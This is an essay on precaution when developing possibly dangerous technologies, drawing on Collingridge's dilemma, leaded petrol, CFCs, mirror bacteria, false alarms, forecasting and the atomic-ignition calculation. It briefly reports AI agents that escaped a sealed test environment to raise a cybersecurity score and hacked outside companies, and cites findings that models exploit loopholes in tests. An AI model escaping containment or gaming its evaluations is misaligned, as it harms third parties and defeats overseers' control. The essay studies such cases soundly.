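# Foreseeability and Precaution in Developing Potentially Dangerous Technologies

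## The problem of deciding before the effects are known

People who develop a new technology often have to decide whether to continue before anyone knows what the technology will do. Nuclear physicists, geneticists, chemists and the builders of particle colliders have all faced that decision, and AI companies face it now. At this stage a developer can still stop, but does not know whether there is good reason to. The main way to find out is to continue, which uses up money, wins customers and makes stopping harder.

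A kind of harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could have expected it with the knowledge available at the time. Precaution means acting against a possible harm before anyone has proved that it is real.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, had broken out of the sealed environment meant to contain them. Once online, they hacked Hugging Face, Modal Labs and possibly other companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the incident forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI was still able to stop, but it learned that it had a reason to do so only after its agents had broken into other companies' computers.

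### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As the philosopher Marvin Croy explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), Collingridge started from two conditions for avoiding a harmful effect. People must know that the technology has or will have the effect, and they must be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time they do, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

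A technology's effects are hard to know early on because, as the law professor Edward Parson explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, they depend on the products people make from it, how widely those products spread, and how habits and institutions adjust around them. None of that exists at the start. Later, the technology is hard to control because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it means changing many things at once. Parson adds that by then some people and firms have an interest in keeping it.

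Leaded petrol, which the United States chose as its main motor fuel in 1925, is an example. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts that Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, told a conference that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease and that conditions would worsen only gradually. Half a century later, a researcher named Needleman measured the lead in milk teeth from thousands of children. Those who lived amid heavy city traffic had up to five times as much lead as those in leafy suburbs, and the more exposed children's IQ scores were four points lower on average. When these results began to appear in 1979, the Lead Industries Association appealed to Congress to abandon or delay planned legislation, according to Mike Sutton's history in *Chemistry World*.

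Henderson foresaw the harm while the choice was still open, but the country did not agree that the warning justified giving up the fuel. Early on, then, people often have some warning of harm but too little proof.

Croy argues that predictability is a matter of degree, since nobody in 1908 could have forecast what the car would do to cities and air, but an engineer in 1990 could have predicted a good deal about the effects of the electric car. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power, and note that Collingridge was never very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. They also argue that much research now has a practical purpose from the beginning, so outsiders can examine that purpose early even when they cannot predict the results. Examining the purpose helps with harms that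 follow from what a developer is trying to do, but much less with accidents.

The record since 1980 is also better than the strictest form of the dilemma implies. Parson explains the successes by looking at knowledge and control separately. Many new technologies do harm in familiar ways. A factory may use an entirely new process but emit smoke with familiar chemistry, for which regulators already have rules. With civilian nuclear power, which Collingridge thought the clearest case of his dilemma, strong control made up for poor knowledge. The danger was concentrated in a small number of plants with expert operators, engineers could build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle. Parson cautions that a few decades with few deaths may be too short a trial for a system whose worst accidents are very rare, and he regards the disposal of high-level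 waste and the diversion of nuclear material to weapons as unsolved problems.

### Collingridge's own answer

Collingridge proposed a response to his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite the dilemma and engage far less with the response. He thought attempts to predict the effects of a new technology were hopeless, so he looked for ways to preserve people's power to change a technology once its effects are known. He advised developers to prefer technologies that stay correctable. He defined a decision as easy to correct when a mistake does only small damage, and people can discover the mistake and repair the damage quickly and cheaply. He treated choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open as equivalent advice.

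In practice this favors many small units over a few large ones, low fixed costs, and development in small steps with constant monitoring. An electricity company that plans twenty small plants can change course after the third, which it could not do if it had put the same money into one giant plant. Collingridge drew on case studies of tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle to identify four warning signs: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialized infrastructure. He also warned that errors can go unnoticed. When energy planners who fear a shortage build for a generous forecast of demand, consumers use more because supply is plentiful, and the forecast appears to have been right.

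Correctability costs money, and Croy's main objection is that nobody can know how much to spend on it. In 1908 no one could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution from cars, because no one knew there would be a problem to monitor. Mistakes are certain, but they may be trivial, and a developer in a hurry to cure a disease may do better with a less flexible plan. Collingridge replied that one can judge flexibility from the system itself, without forecasting what will happen to it. He seems to be right that options can be ranked this way, since anyone can see that the small plants are easier to abandon than the giant one. But to decide whether the extra flexibility is worth its cost, a developer also needs at least a rough idea of how bad the mistakes could be. Croy's own rule, that some of the options under development should be correctable, is weaker and requires less foresight.

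The advice fails when nobody can undo the first error. A mistake can be corrected only if someone notices it while there are still means to put it right. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control of the most capable AI models, sets the same condition, that information must arrive while intervention can still change the course of events. Parson attaches a similar condition to the success of environmental law. Regulators have usually cleaned up after the damage began, which works only as long as nature can recover and does not suddenly collapse.

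Collingridge's rule for such cases was to avoid decisions that people cannot take in small steps. Read strictly, the rule forbids any project with an irreversible worst case, however unlikely, and Liebert and Schmidt note that his criteria, taken seriously, could mean the end of new technology. If decision-makers apply it more loosely, they have to estimate how probable the disaster is, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had hoped to do without.

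Past survival does not settle much either. Parson looks at three lines of research in which some experts feared catastrophe: the first experiments in recombinant DNA (joining genetic material from different organisms), work that made deadly flu viruses more transmissible, and high-energy particle colliders. Control over the research was unusually strong, since public agencies paid for much of it and the researchers knew one another, but knowledge of the risks was unusually weak. The DNA and collider research went ahead after expert review, and nothing terrible happened. Parson allows that the reviews may have assessed the risks responsibly, or that they may have been closer to ritual and the world was lucky.

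### What a creator can fail to foresee

Harm is foreseeable if people can predict what kind of harm will occur, even if they cannot predict the exact event. Henderson expected slow, widespread poisoning, which is what happened, though he could not have known which children's teeth Needleman would later test. Creators can fail to foresee the kind of harm in three different ways.

People deciding whether to develop a technology may not know about one of its physical effects. Chlorofluorocarbons, a family of chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, seemed harmless until 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorine from them could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Parson thinks a newly discovered mechanism of harm is a better predictor of trouble than a new technology. Scientists sincerely disagree about such a mechanism at first, and companies with something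 to lose join in.

A complex system may also behave in a way that nobody designed, even when its makers understand each part. Serious failures in reactors and power grids result from long chains of events, and they are so rare that most operators never see one. OpenAI's escaped agents are another example of behaviour that nobody designed. Five months earlier, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had reported that AI models were exploiting loopholes in developers' tests more often, and had warned that a failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low. On that evidence, a careful developer could have expected an agent to cheat by some route the testers had left open, but could hardly have expected a break-in at Hugging Face in particular.

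Other people may also use an invention in ways its developers did not foresee. Sollie recalls in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* that Alexander Graham Bell designed the telephone for business and could not imagine anyone using it privately. The builders of ARPANET wanted a closed network for academic and military use, and it grew into the internet. Unplanned uses can also do harm, as when drivers use smartphones. This is probably the hardest of the three problems to deal with, because the same capability serves good and bad ends and any control has to reach the users. When Parson wrote, gene-editing kits were coming on sale for about $200. He argued that if thousands of hobbyists own one, society can either step in earlier, at the research stage, or hope for the best.

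A laboratory test may reveal a toxic effect, but not what other people will want to do with the product. Genus and Stirling add that some accountability remains even when no one could reasonably have foreseen a particular impact, because someone chose to push innovation in that direction rather than another.

### Two ways to be wrong

A developer who decides without full knowledge can err by continuing with something harmful or by stopping something harmless. The two errors hurt different people. According to Parson, the benefits of an innovation are usually expected and immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be unexpected, delayed and spread over everyone. So when a developer wrongly continues, the developer and the first customers have often benefited before the damage appears, and much of the damage falls on people who never bought the product.

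When a developer wrongly abandons a technology, the developer loses the investment and future users lose the technology's benefits. Nobody can identify the patients whom an abandoned drug would have cured. A false alarm, a warning that led to precaution against a harm that was not real, is also hard to recognize afterward, because a technology that no one builds produces no evidence of its safety. People may also die if the abandoned technology would have replaced something more dangerous. Parson cites estimates of about 4,000 eventual cancer deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident and 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone.

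Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Incentives are also likely to bias whoever decides. A company that counts only its own gains and losses has reason to continue development, since others will bear much of the harm. A regulator who is blamed for disasters but not for cures that never arrived has reason to stop it.

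Development of a technology can be paused or slowed, as well as continued at full speed or abandoned for good. A pause, or moratorium, stops a defined kind of work and is meant to end at a set time or once the work meets a stated condition. Pacing slows development so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The inevitability argument against both pausing and pacing is that somebody will build the technology whatever one developer or country does, so restraint is pointless or even harmful.

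### The order of the questions

It makes little sense to argue about the length of a pause before knowing what the pause is for. Someone who has to make the decision, or to judge it, can take the questions roughly in this order:

1. What kinds of harm could the technology cause, and has anyone looked for them properly?
2. If someone has an argument that disaster is impossible, how likely is the argument itself to be wrong? Do cautionary stories add anything to the evidence?
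3. Once a kind of harm is foreseeable, what does the developer owe to the people who would suffer it?
4. Which rule should settle the choice while doubt remains: one that weighs every outcome by its probability, or some form of the precautionary principle, which permits or requires action before proof?
5. What would a delay cost, and what could people learn or build in the time it buys?
6. Would someone else build the technology anyway, and how much difference would that make?
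7. If the answer is to pause, which work stops, who checks that it has stopped, and what has to be true before it starts again?

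## Looking for harms in advance, and how often it has worked

A vague worry that a new technology might be dangerous gives a developer little to act on. Someone has to work out how the harm would happen. Some organizations search widely: the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026), for example, draws on 192 scientists and technologists to identify where new science is likely to affect the UN's work. Such a survey can tell a government which fields to watch, but a laboratory deciding whether to go on with one project needs a narrower search. It can search in four steps:

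1. List the ways the technology could cause harm. Write each one as a chain of physical events, so that people can check every link separately.
2. Show the list to specialists in the fields the technology would affect, which are often not the fields that produced it.
3. Pick out any harm that nobody could reverse or that would spread by itself. These deserve attention even if they seem unlikely, because nobody would get a chance to correct the mistake.
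4. Write down what evidence would change the conclusion, in either direction, before anyone goes looking for it.

Biologists have recently gone through all of this with mirror bacteria, though not in this order, and they began by leaving out the outsiders.

### Why mirror bacteria seemed harmless

Many molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth relies almost entirely on one form of each, with right-handed building blocks for DNA and RNA and left-handed ones for proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and evolution cannot produce one because it would have to reverse all of a cell's molecules at once.

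Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and long strands of mirror DNA, and other researchers are learning to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. Once both methods work, a laboratory might be able to combine them to build a mirror cell, as Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life*.

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) recounts that after a team reported the first mirror-image protein in 1992, chemists at Purdue University promptly pointed out that ordinary life would have no way to attack an escaped mirror organism. Synthetic biologists did not seriously consider the threat because a whole mirror organism seemed so far off.

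Scientists also had reasons to think mirror bacteria would be harmless. In 2010, the geneticist George Church at first said that mirror pathogens could not infect people, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reported that many of the scientists who later warned about mirror bacteria had assumed the bacteria would find too little to eat outside a laboratory. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, at first thought the body would cope because mammals can make antibodies against any shape.

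In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days in northern Virginia choosing bold ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund. They were enthusiastic about mirror bacteria, which might show how life began or make drugs that do not provoke the immune system. That year the foundation awarded $3 million to a team that planned to build synthetic mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the meeting, later said that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist had been there. Chemists had also not realized how far biologists had got with synthetic cells, and biologists had not realized how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become.

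### What immunologists and ecologists added

The outside review began with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that had no plans to build anything itself and had been compiling research on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study threats that included mirror life. Esvelt grew worried as he read about immunology and microbial ecology. In February 2022 he explained his concerns to David Relman, an infectious-disease specialist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman raised them with ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he knew, with the same hope. By late 2023 this had become a formal exercise in which experts tried to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

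Immunologists found that the immune response to mirror bacteria could fail before the body begins making antibodies. Cells called macrophages first have to detect an invader and take hold of it, Hand told Ornes, and they do so with chiral proteins. If these proteins do not fit a mirror bacterium, the body may never start to respond. In experiments that Adamala and colleagues cite, mirror proteins also resisted being cut into the fragments that the immune system uses to raise antibodies, and did not reliably trigger antibody production. Plants may also fail to respond, because their receptors fit particular pathogens and would not fit the mirror versions, according to The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"*.

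Research in ecology and microbiology countered the argument that mirror bacteria would starve. Some nutrients have no handedness, and *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, can grow on those alone, so its mirror version could too. Many natural environments, including the insides of possible hosts, contain enough of these nutrients for it to grow. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and most of the antibiotics that competing microbes produce might not work on it. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from JCVI, the institute where Glass works, notes that single-celled predators might swallow mirror bacteria but fail to digest them.

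In the full scenario, a mirror bacterium escapes, finds enough food, and has few things that can kill it. It enters animals through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, as ordinary bacteria do all the time, but the immune system does not clear it, and it multiplies until the host is ill or dead. The evidence is better for some steps than for others. Growth on nutrients without handedness follows closely from what ordinary bacteria do. The argument about the immune system rests partly on experiments with mirror proteins, which are much simpler than a living cell. The prediction that the bacterium would spread across ecosystems is inferred from how invasive species behave when they have few natural enemies.

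Bacteria reproduce, so this harm would spread by itself, and Adamala and colleagues could find no way to reverse the spread. Engineers might make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that only a laboratory can supply, but mutation or human error could defeat that safeguard, and someone could later remove it deliberately. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and some fields, but nobody could spread them through every ecosystem on Earth. RAND's *Mirror Life* concludes that the usual practice of monitoring a technology and managing harms as they appear would not work here. Collingridge's advice to prefer correctable mistakes leads to the same conclusion.

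### The 2024 warning and the dissent

*Science* published the warning in December 2024, with 38 authors from ten countries and a 299-page technical report. Church signed it, as did Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, who had held the 2019 grant. Most of the authors had started out sceptical. They judged that the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away, and two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in the online magazine Think Global Health. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) still gave that range in November 2026.

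"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and asked funders to state publicly that they will not pay for it. It also called for stopping anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of the chemical units used to assemble mirror DNA. It proposed no new limits on mirror molecules for medicine. The paper said this advice should change only if there is compelling evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

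Relman has said that the group looked for a fatal flaw in its logic for several years and could not find one, according to Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*. That failure shows that the harm is plausible, but not that it is likely. The group did not put a probability on it, and the scientists are not sure the threat would be grave, according to JCVI's account.

Critics have disputed several steps in the argument that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought the *Science* article gave readers a more inflated view of the danger than the technical report did. According to a summary by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), he thought the article did not look closely enough at what the immune system can do, how complicated it is for a microbe to cause disease, or the many drugs that might work. Andrew Ellington,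 a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, argued in *Scientific American* that mirror bacteria would compete badly and not survive well. Others note that some sugars called glycans already occur in both mirror-image forms, even on pathogens, and that the immune system recognizes both. Slides from a workshop at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reduce most of the case to the suppositions that mirror life would have few predators and that immune systems would fail to recognize it.

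Some of the dispute can be tested without the danger of releasing a mirror bacterium. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of that workshop in September 2025, lists questions that participants wanted answered, including how animals or laboratory-grown tissues respond to mirror proteins, whether the response changes after repeated exposure, how mirror and natural organisms would compete for food, and whether anything like a mirror organism already exists in nature. A strong immune response to a range of mirror components would considerably weaken the case against mirror bacteria, while a weak one would strengthen it. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that grew out of the warning, had requested the workshop, yet participants said that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking.

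Few of the critics want anyone to build a mirror bacterium. They object mainly to restrictions on earlier steps. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks a mirror organism is far beyond present science. He wants to continue work on a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, because it could produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry does. Adamala would stop at the ribosome because she thinks getting from there to a living cell would be fairly easy. Ellington has doubts about the danger, but he also suggested at the workshop that the mirror ribosome might be a red line.

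A ban on mirror organisms would mean giving up some benefits. Adamala and colleagues hold that chemists can make useful mirror molecules by other means. According to a UK government science advice note, however, chemical synthesis cannot yet make some promising mirror components at scale, and the wish to do so is a main reason for wanting a mirror organism. That benefit is real, but small compared with the harm that Adamala and colleagues describe.

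### Mirror life in 2026

Governments and international bodies have mostly agreed with the warning. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board asked for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. It rated the risk from mirror molecules as low and the risk from self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high, according to United Nations University. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. On July 20 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. Stopping all such work, including privately funded work, would require further legislation.

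*Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, written for The Straits Times by organizers of a September conference in Singapore, notes that no binding global ban exists. An article in Think Global Health said that, to its authors' knowledge, all work aimed at mirror bacteria had halted. Work that would make them easier to create continues. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported SpudCell, a cell of normal handedness assembled from non-living chemicals. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in January that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time to a mirror bacterium. The estimate of 10 to 30 years therefore depends partly on progress in AI.

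The search for harm worked here in that people found a serious possibility of it while they could still stop with little loss. Nobody knows whether they were right, and the cases with known outcomes are older.

### Thomas Midgley's two products

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, led the development of two products that later did damage around the world. In 1921 he found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Physicians had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, and Midgley had to take time off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. *A "Gift of God"?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes the deaths of workers who made the additive, including five men at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey in October 1924.

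These deaths led to the conference of May 1925, at which Yandell Henderson predicted the slow poisoning of the public. A committee then examined drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but cautioned that wider use over a longer time might have different results and called for more study. For the next four decades, the industry paid for most of the research.

Midgley's other product was the chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues produced a gas that did not burn and was not poisonous. At a meeting of chemists in 1930, he inhaled some and blew out a candle with it.

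Thomas Midgley had looked for the known harms of refrigerants and removed them when he developed CFCs. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also led them to damage the ozone layer. They hardly break down near the ground, so they last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. No chemist could have worked this out in 1928. Sydney Chapman published the first chemical theory of the ozone layer in 1930, and James Lovelock did not measure CFCs in the open air until about forty years later. In 1973, Lovelock and his colleagues wrote that the compounds posed no conceivable hazard. Molina and Rowland proposed the mechanism for ozone damage the following year.

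Governments nevertheless acted much faster on CFCs, whose harm was unforeseen, than on leaded petrol. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited CFCs, was agreed in 1987, 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper. The United States took 71 years after Henderson's warning to finish removing lead from petrol for road vehicles. Henderson had only a prediction, whereas by 1987 scientists had found the ozone hole over Antarctica and a few chemical companies expected to be able to make substitutes.

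### Late lessons and false alarms

The European Environment Agency has collected many such histories in *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume, published in 2001, has 14 case studies, and the second, published in 2013, adds 20 more, including the one on leaded petrol. The agency asked the writers of each case when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did or failed to do about it, and what followed. The gap between warning and action was often decades long. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last common form of asbestos in 1999.

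The agency chose its cases largely because the harm had turned out to be real. The cases are good evidence that ignoring a sound warning can lead to great harm, but they can't be used to estimate how many warnings are sound, because anyone who searches backward from a known disaster will nearly always find someone who saw trouble coming.

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner in the 2013 volume, examines a complaint critics often make, that precaution leads governments to regulate harmless things. Hansen, Tickner and a colleague had searched the literature for critics' examples and interviewed experts on regulation, and found 88 alleged false alarms. They then checked each against current science and asked whether a regulator had acted against a risk that proved not to exist.

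Only four of the 88 passed: the swine flu scare of 1976, the artificial sweetener saccharin, food irradiation as a danger to consumers, and southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner put the others into several groups. In some cases the risk was real after all, scientists still disagreed about it, or nobody had regulated anything. In others, a measure against one risk had increased another, or critics had defined the risk too narrowly.

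The 88 cases are those that critics happened to complain about, so four out of 88, or under 5 percent, does not mean that 95 percent of warnings are justified. The list omits warnings that everyone has forgotten and the thousands of sound measures that nobody complained about. The way the cases were sorted also affects the figure. A case that scientists still dispute may later prove to be a false alarm, and a warning that regulators ignored can be wrong without counting as a regulatory mistake.

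The review shows only that people who say precaution often goes wrong have given mostly bad examples. To learn how often warnings are right, someone would have to collect every credible warning from a given period, without knowing the outcomes, and then check how each one turned out.

### Fears that came to nothing

Wrong warnings are easy to find. In early 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people. No pandemic followed, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can paralyse, for every 100,000 people who received it. The US government listed saccharin as a suspected carcinogen because it caused bladder tumours in rats, but removed it from the list in 2000 because the tumours arose through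 a process that does not occur in humans.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines did occur, but they killed far fewer people than that, partly because farmers were adopting much more productive crops. The bioethicist Leon Kass argued in 1971 that doctors could not rule out serious damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilization. More than ten million such children have since been born, the great majority of them healthy. The early fears about recombinant DNA did not come true either, and physicists' worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere proved groundless.

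In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an AI model that wrote passable paragraphs, because people might use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released the model in stages and published the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Some of these forecasters argued poorly. Ehrlich, for instance, underestimated farmers' ability to respond. The flu officials acted on a reasonable chance of something terrible, which can be the right decision even if nothing happens. It can also be hard to tell a mistaken warning from a successful one. Programmers spent years correcting software that could not handle dates after 1999, and when the year 2000 passed quietly, some people decided the problem had been imaginary.

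### How well people forecast AI

Histories of this kind depend on what somebody later chose to remember. A forecasting tournament avoids this problem because participants write down probabilities in advance and the organizers score them all. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament on long-term dangers to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, held between June and October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and the others were mostly experts on particular risks such as AI or nuclear war.

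The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The two groups argued for months, with prizes for persuasion, but hardly came closer to agreeing.

Nobody can score those predictions yet, but the participants had also answered questions about the next few years. In September 2025 the institute published a follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which found that both groups had underestimated AI. Four of the questions covered AI's performance on two sets of exam problems, a test of reading long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students. On average, superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent chance to the outcomes that occurred on these questions, and experts 24.6 percent. AI systems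 reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of that happening by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent.

Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict the best score an AI model would reach on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022. They expected about 13 percent, but the actual score was 50 percent.

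The follow-up gives little support for favoring the experts, though they were less wrong about AI and more worried about it. Across all the questions whose deadlines had passed, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who did better were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction. The tests also measured what AI can do, which does not necessarily lead to harm. But the errors do affect how much time there is to prepare. A developer who expects a dangerous ability in ten years will plan safeguards on that schedule, and recent experience with AI suggests that the ability may arrive sooner. Mirror bacteria may also arrive sooner than expected, to the extent that AI can speed up the biology.

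### Hindsight bias

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of a little-known war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34 percent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57 percent. Readers told of a different ending tended to rate that one as more likely. Asking people to answer as if they did not know the outcome did little to reduce the bias.

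People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various results of the trips were. When the students later tried to recall their answers, they generally overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

Knowing that a harm occurred can change people's judgments about precaution. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski described a city that had to decide whether to pay for flood protection. Of the people who judged the decision in advance, 24 percent thought the city should pay. When others learned that the city had not paid and a flood had followed, 57 percent found it negligent.

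Hindsight makes correct warnings look more obvious, and false alarms more foolish, than they were at the time. Henderson's 1925 speech now seems prophetic, but serious doctors on the committee examined the drivers and found nothing alarming. A historian looking for the "first credible warning" about asbestos already knows which of the many complaints about factory dust to pick out. The flu officials of 1976 look foolish now, although the virus they faced really was spreading between people. In 1928, the stability of Midgley's gas looked like its best quality, so the need to ask where the gas would end up was less obvious than it is today.

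The remedy is to judge a warning by what people could know at the time, preferably from documents they wrote before the outcome. It helps if the person judging does not know the outcome, though this is hardly possible with famous cases. Dated forecasts with probabilities are better still. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria have left a dated record of their reasoning and doubts, which will make them easier to judge fairly than Henderson, though a probability would have helped further.

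### Which harms people foresee well

People foresee a harm best when its mechanism is familiar and only the setting is new. Everyone at the 1925 conference knew that lead was poisonous, and they argued about the dose. The same holds for many industrial dusts and fumes, and Edward Parson's observation that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways suggests that such cases are common. In these cases, officials and companies usually had the warning and did not act on it.

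Looking for harms in advance works badly when nobody has discovered the mechanism, as with CFCs and ozone. Consulting more specialists when CFCs were invented in 1928 would not have helped. Forecasts of timing are also weak, and in AI they have recently tended to underestimate how much progress would come and how soon. Predictions that depend on how millions of people will respond can also fail, as Ehrlich's predictions of famine did when farmers raised their yields.

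The warning about mirror bacteria deserves more weight than bare speculation but less than Henderson's did, because scientists know a good deal about most links in the chain but have never observed the whole of it. The third step of the search adds some weight, because harm from an organism that copies itself would be discovered too late to stop.

When a search for harms finds nothing, the result is good evidence of safety if the likely dangers are familiar ones, such as poisoning or fire, and competent people have tested for them. It is much weaker evidence for something that will last for decades or multiply in places that nobody has studied. A developer can usually find out whether a product will persist or copy itself without knowing what harm it might do. Midgley's colleagues could have established that CFCs would persist, even though they could not have worked out the ozone chemistry.

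## How far to trust a calculation that rules out disaster

Developers sometimes identify a possible harm too terrible to test by experiment, so they have to rely on a calculation to rule it out. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb were in this position from 1942.

### The fear of igniting the air

That summer a small group of physicists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss how a fission bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If the bomb made the air hot enough for fusion to start, and that fusion made the neighbouring air hot enough to fuse too, the reaction might spread around the planet.

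Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to the Michigan holiday home of his superior, Arthur Compton, to discuss the danger that a bomb might ignite the air. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that both men thought only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, did a first calculation. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding ignition "just incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

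However, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The mathematician Richard Hamming (1998) recalls that a colleague at Los Alamos asked him to check some figures. When he asked what they were for, he learned that they gave the probability that the test bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere. Hamming reported that the arithmetic seemed correct, but that he could not vouch for the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen because no experiment could have reached the necessary energies. The colleague answered that he wanted him to check the arithmetic, not the physics.

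### What the 1946 report calculated

The first bomb test, Trinity, took place in July 1945 and did not ignite the air. A year later Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy.

When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, a unit physicists use for the energy of single particles. The fragments collide with other nuclei and heat them. But the hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so they carry the energy away. The reaction can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than the X-rays remove it.

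Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of energy loss to energy gain the "safety factor". If it is above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the reaction dies out. Where they lacked measurements, they chose numbers that exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for example, that any two nitrogen nuclei that met with enough energy would fuse, and that every fusion would release the full 17.7 million electronvolts.

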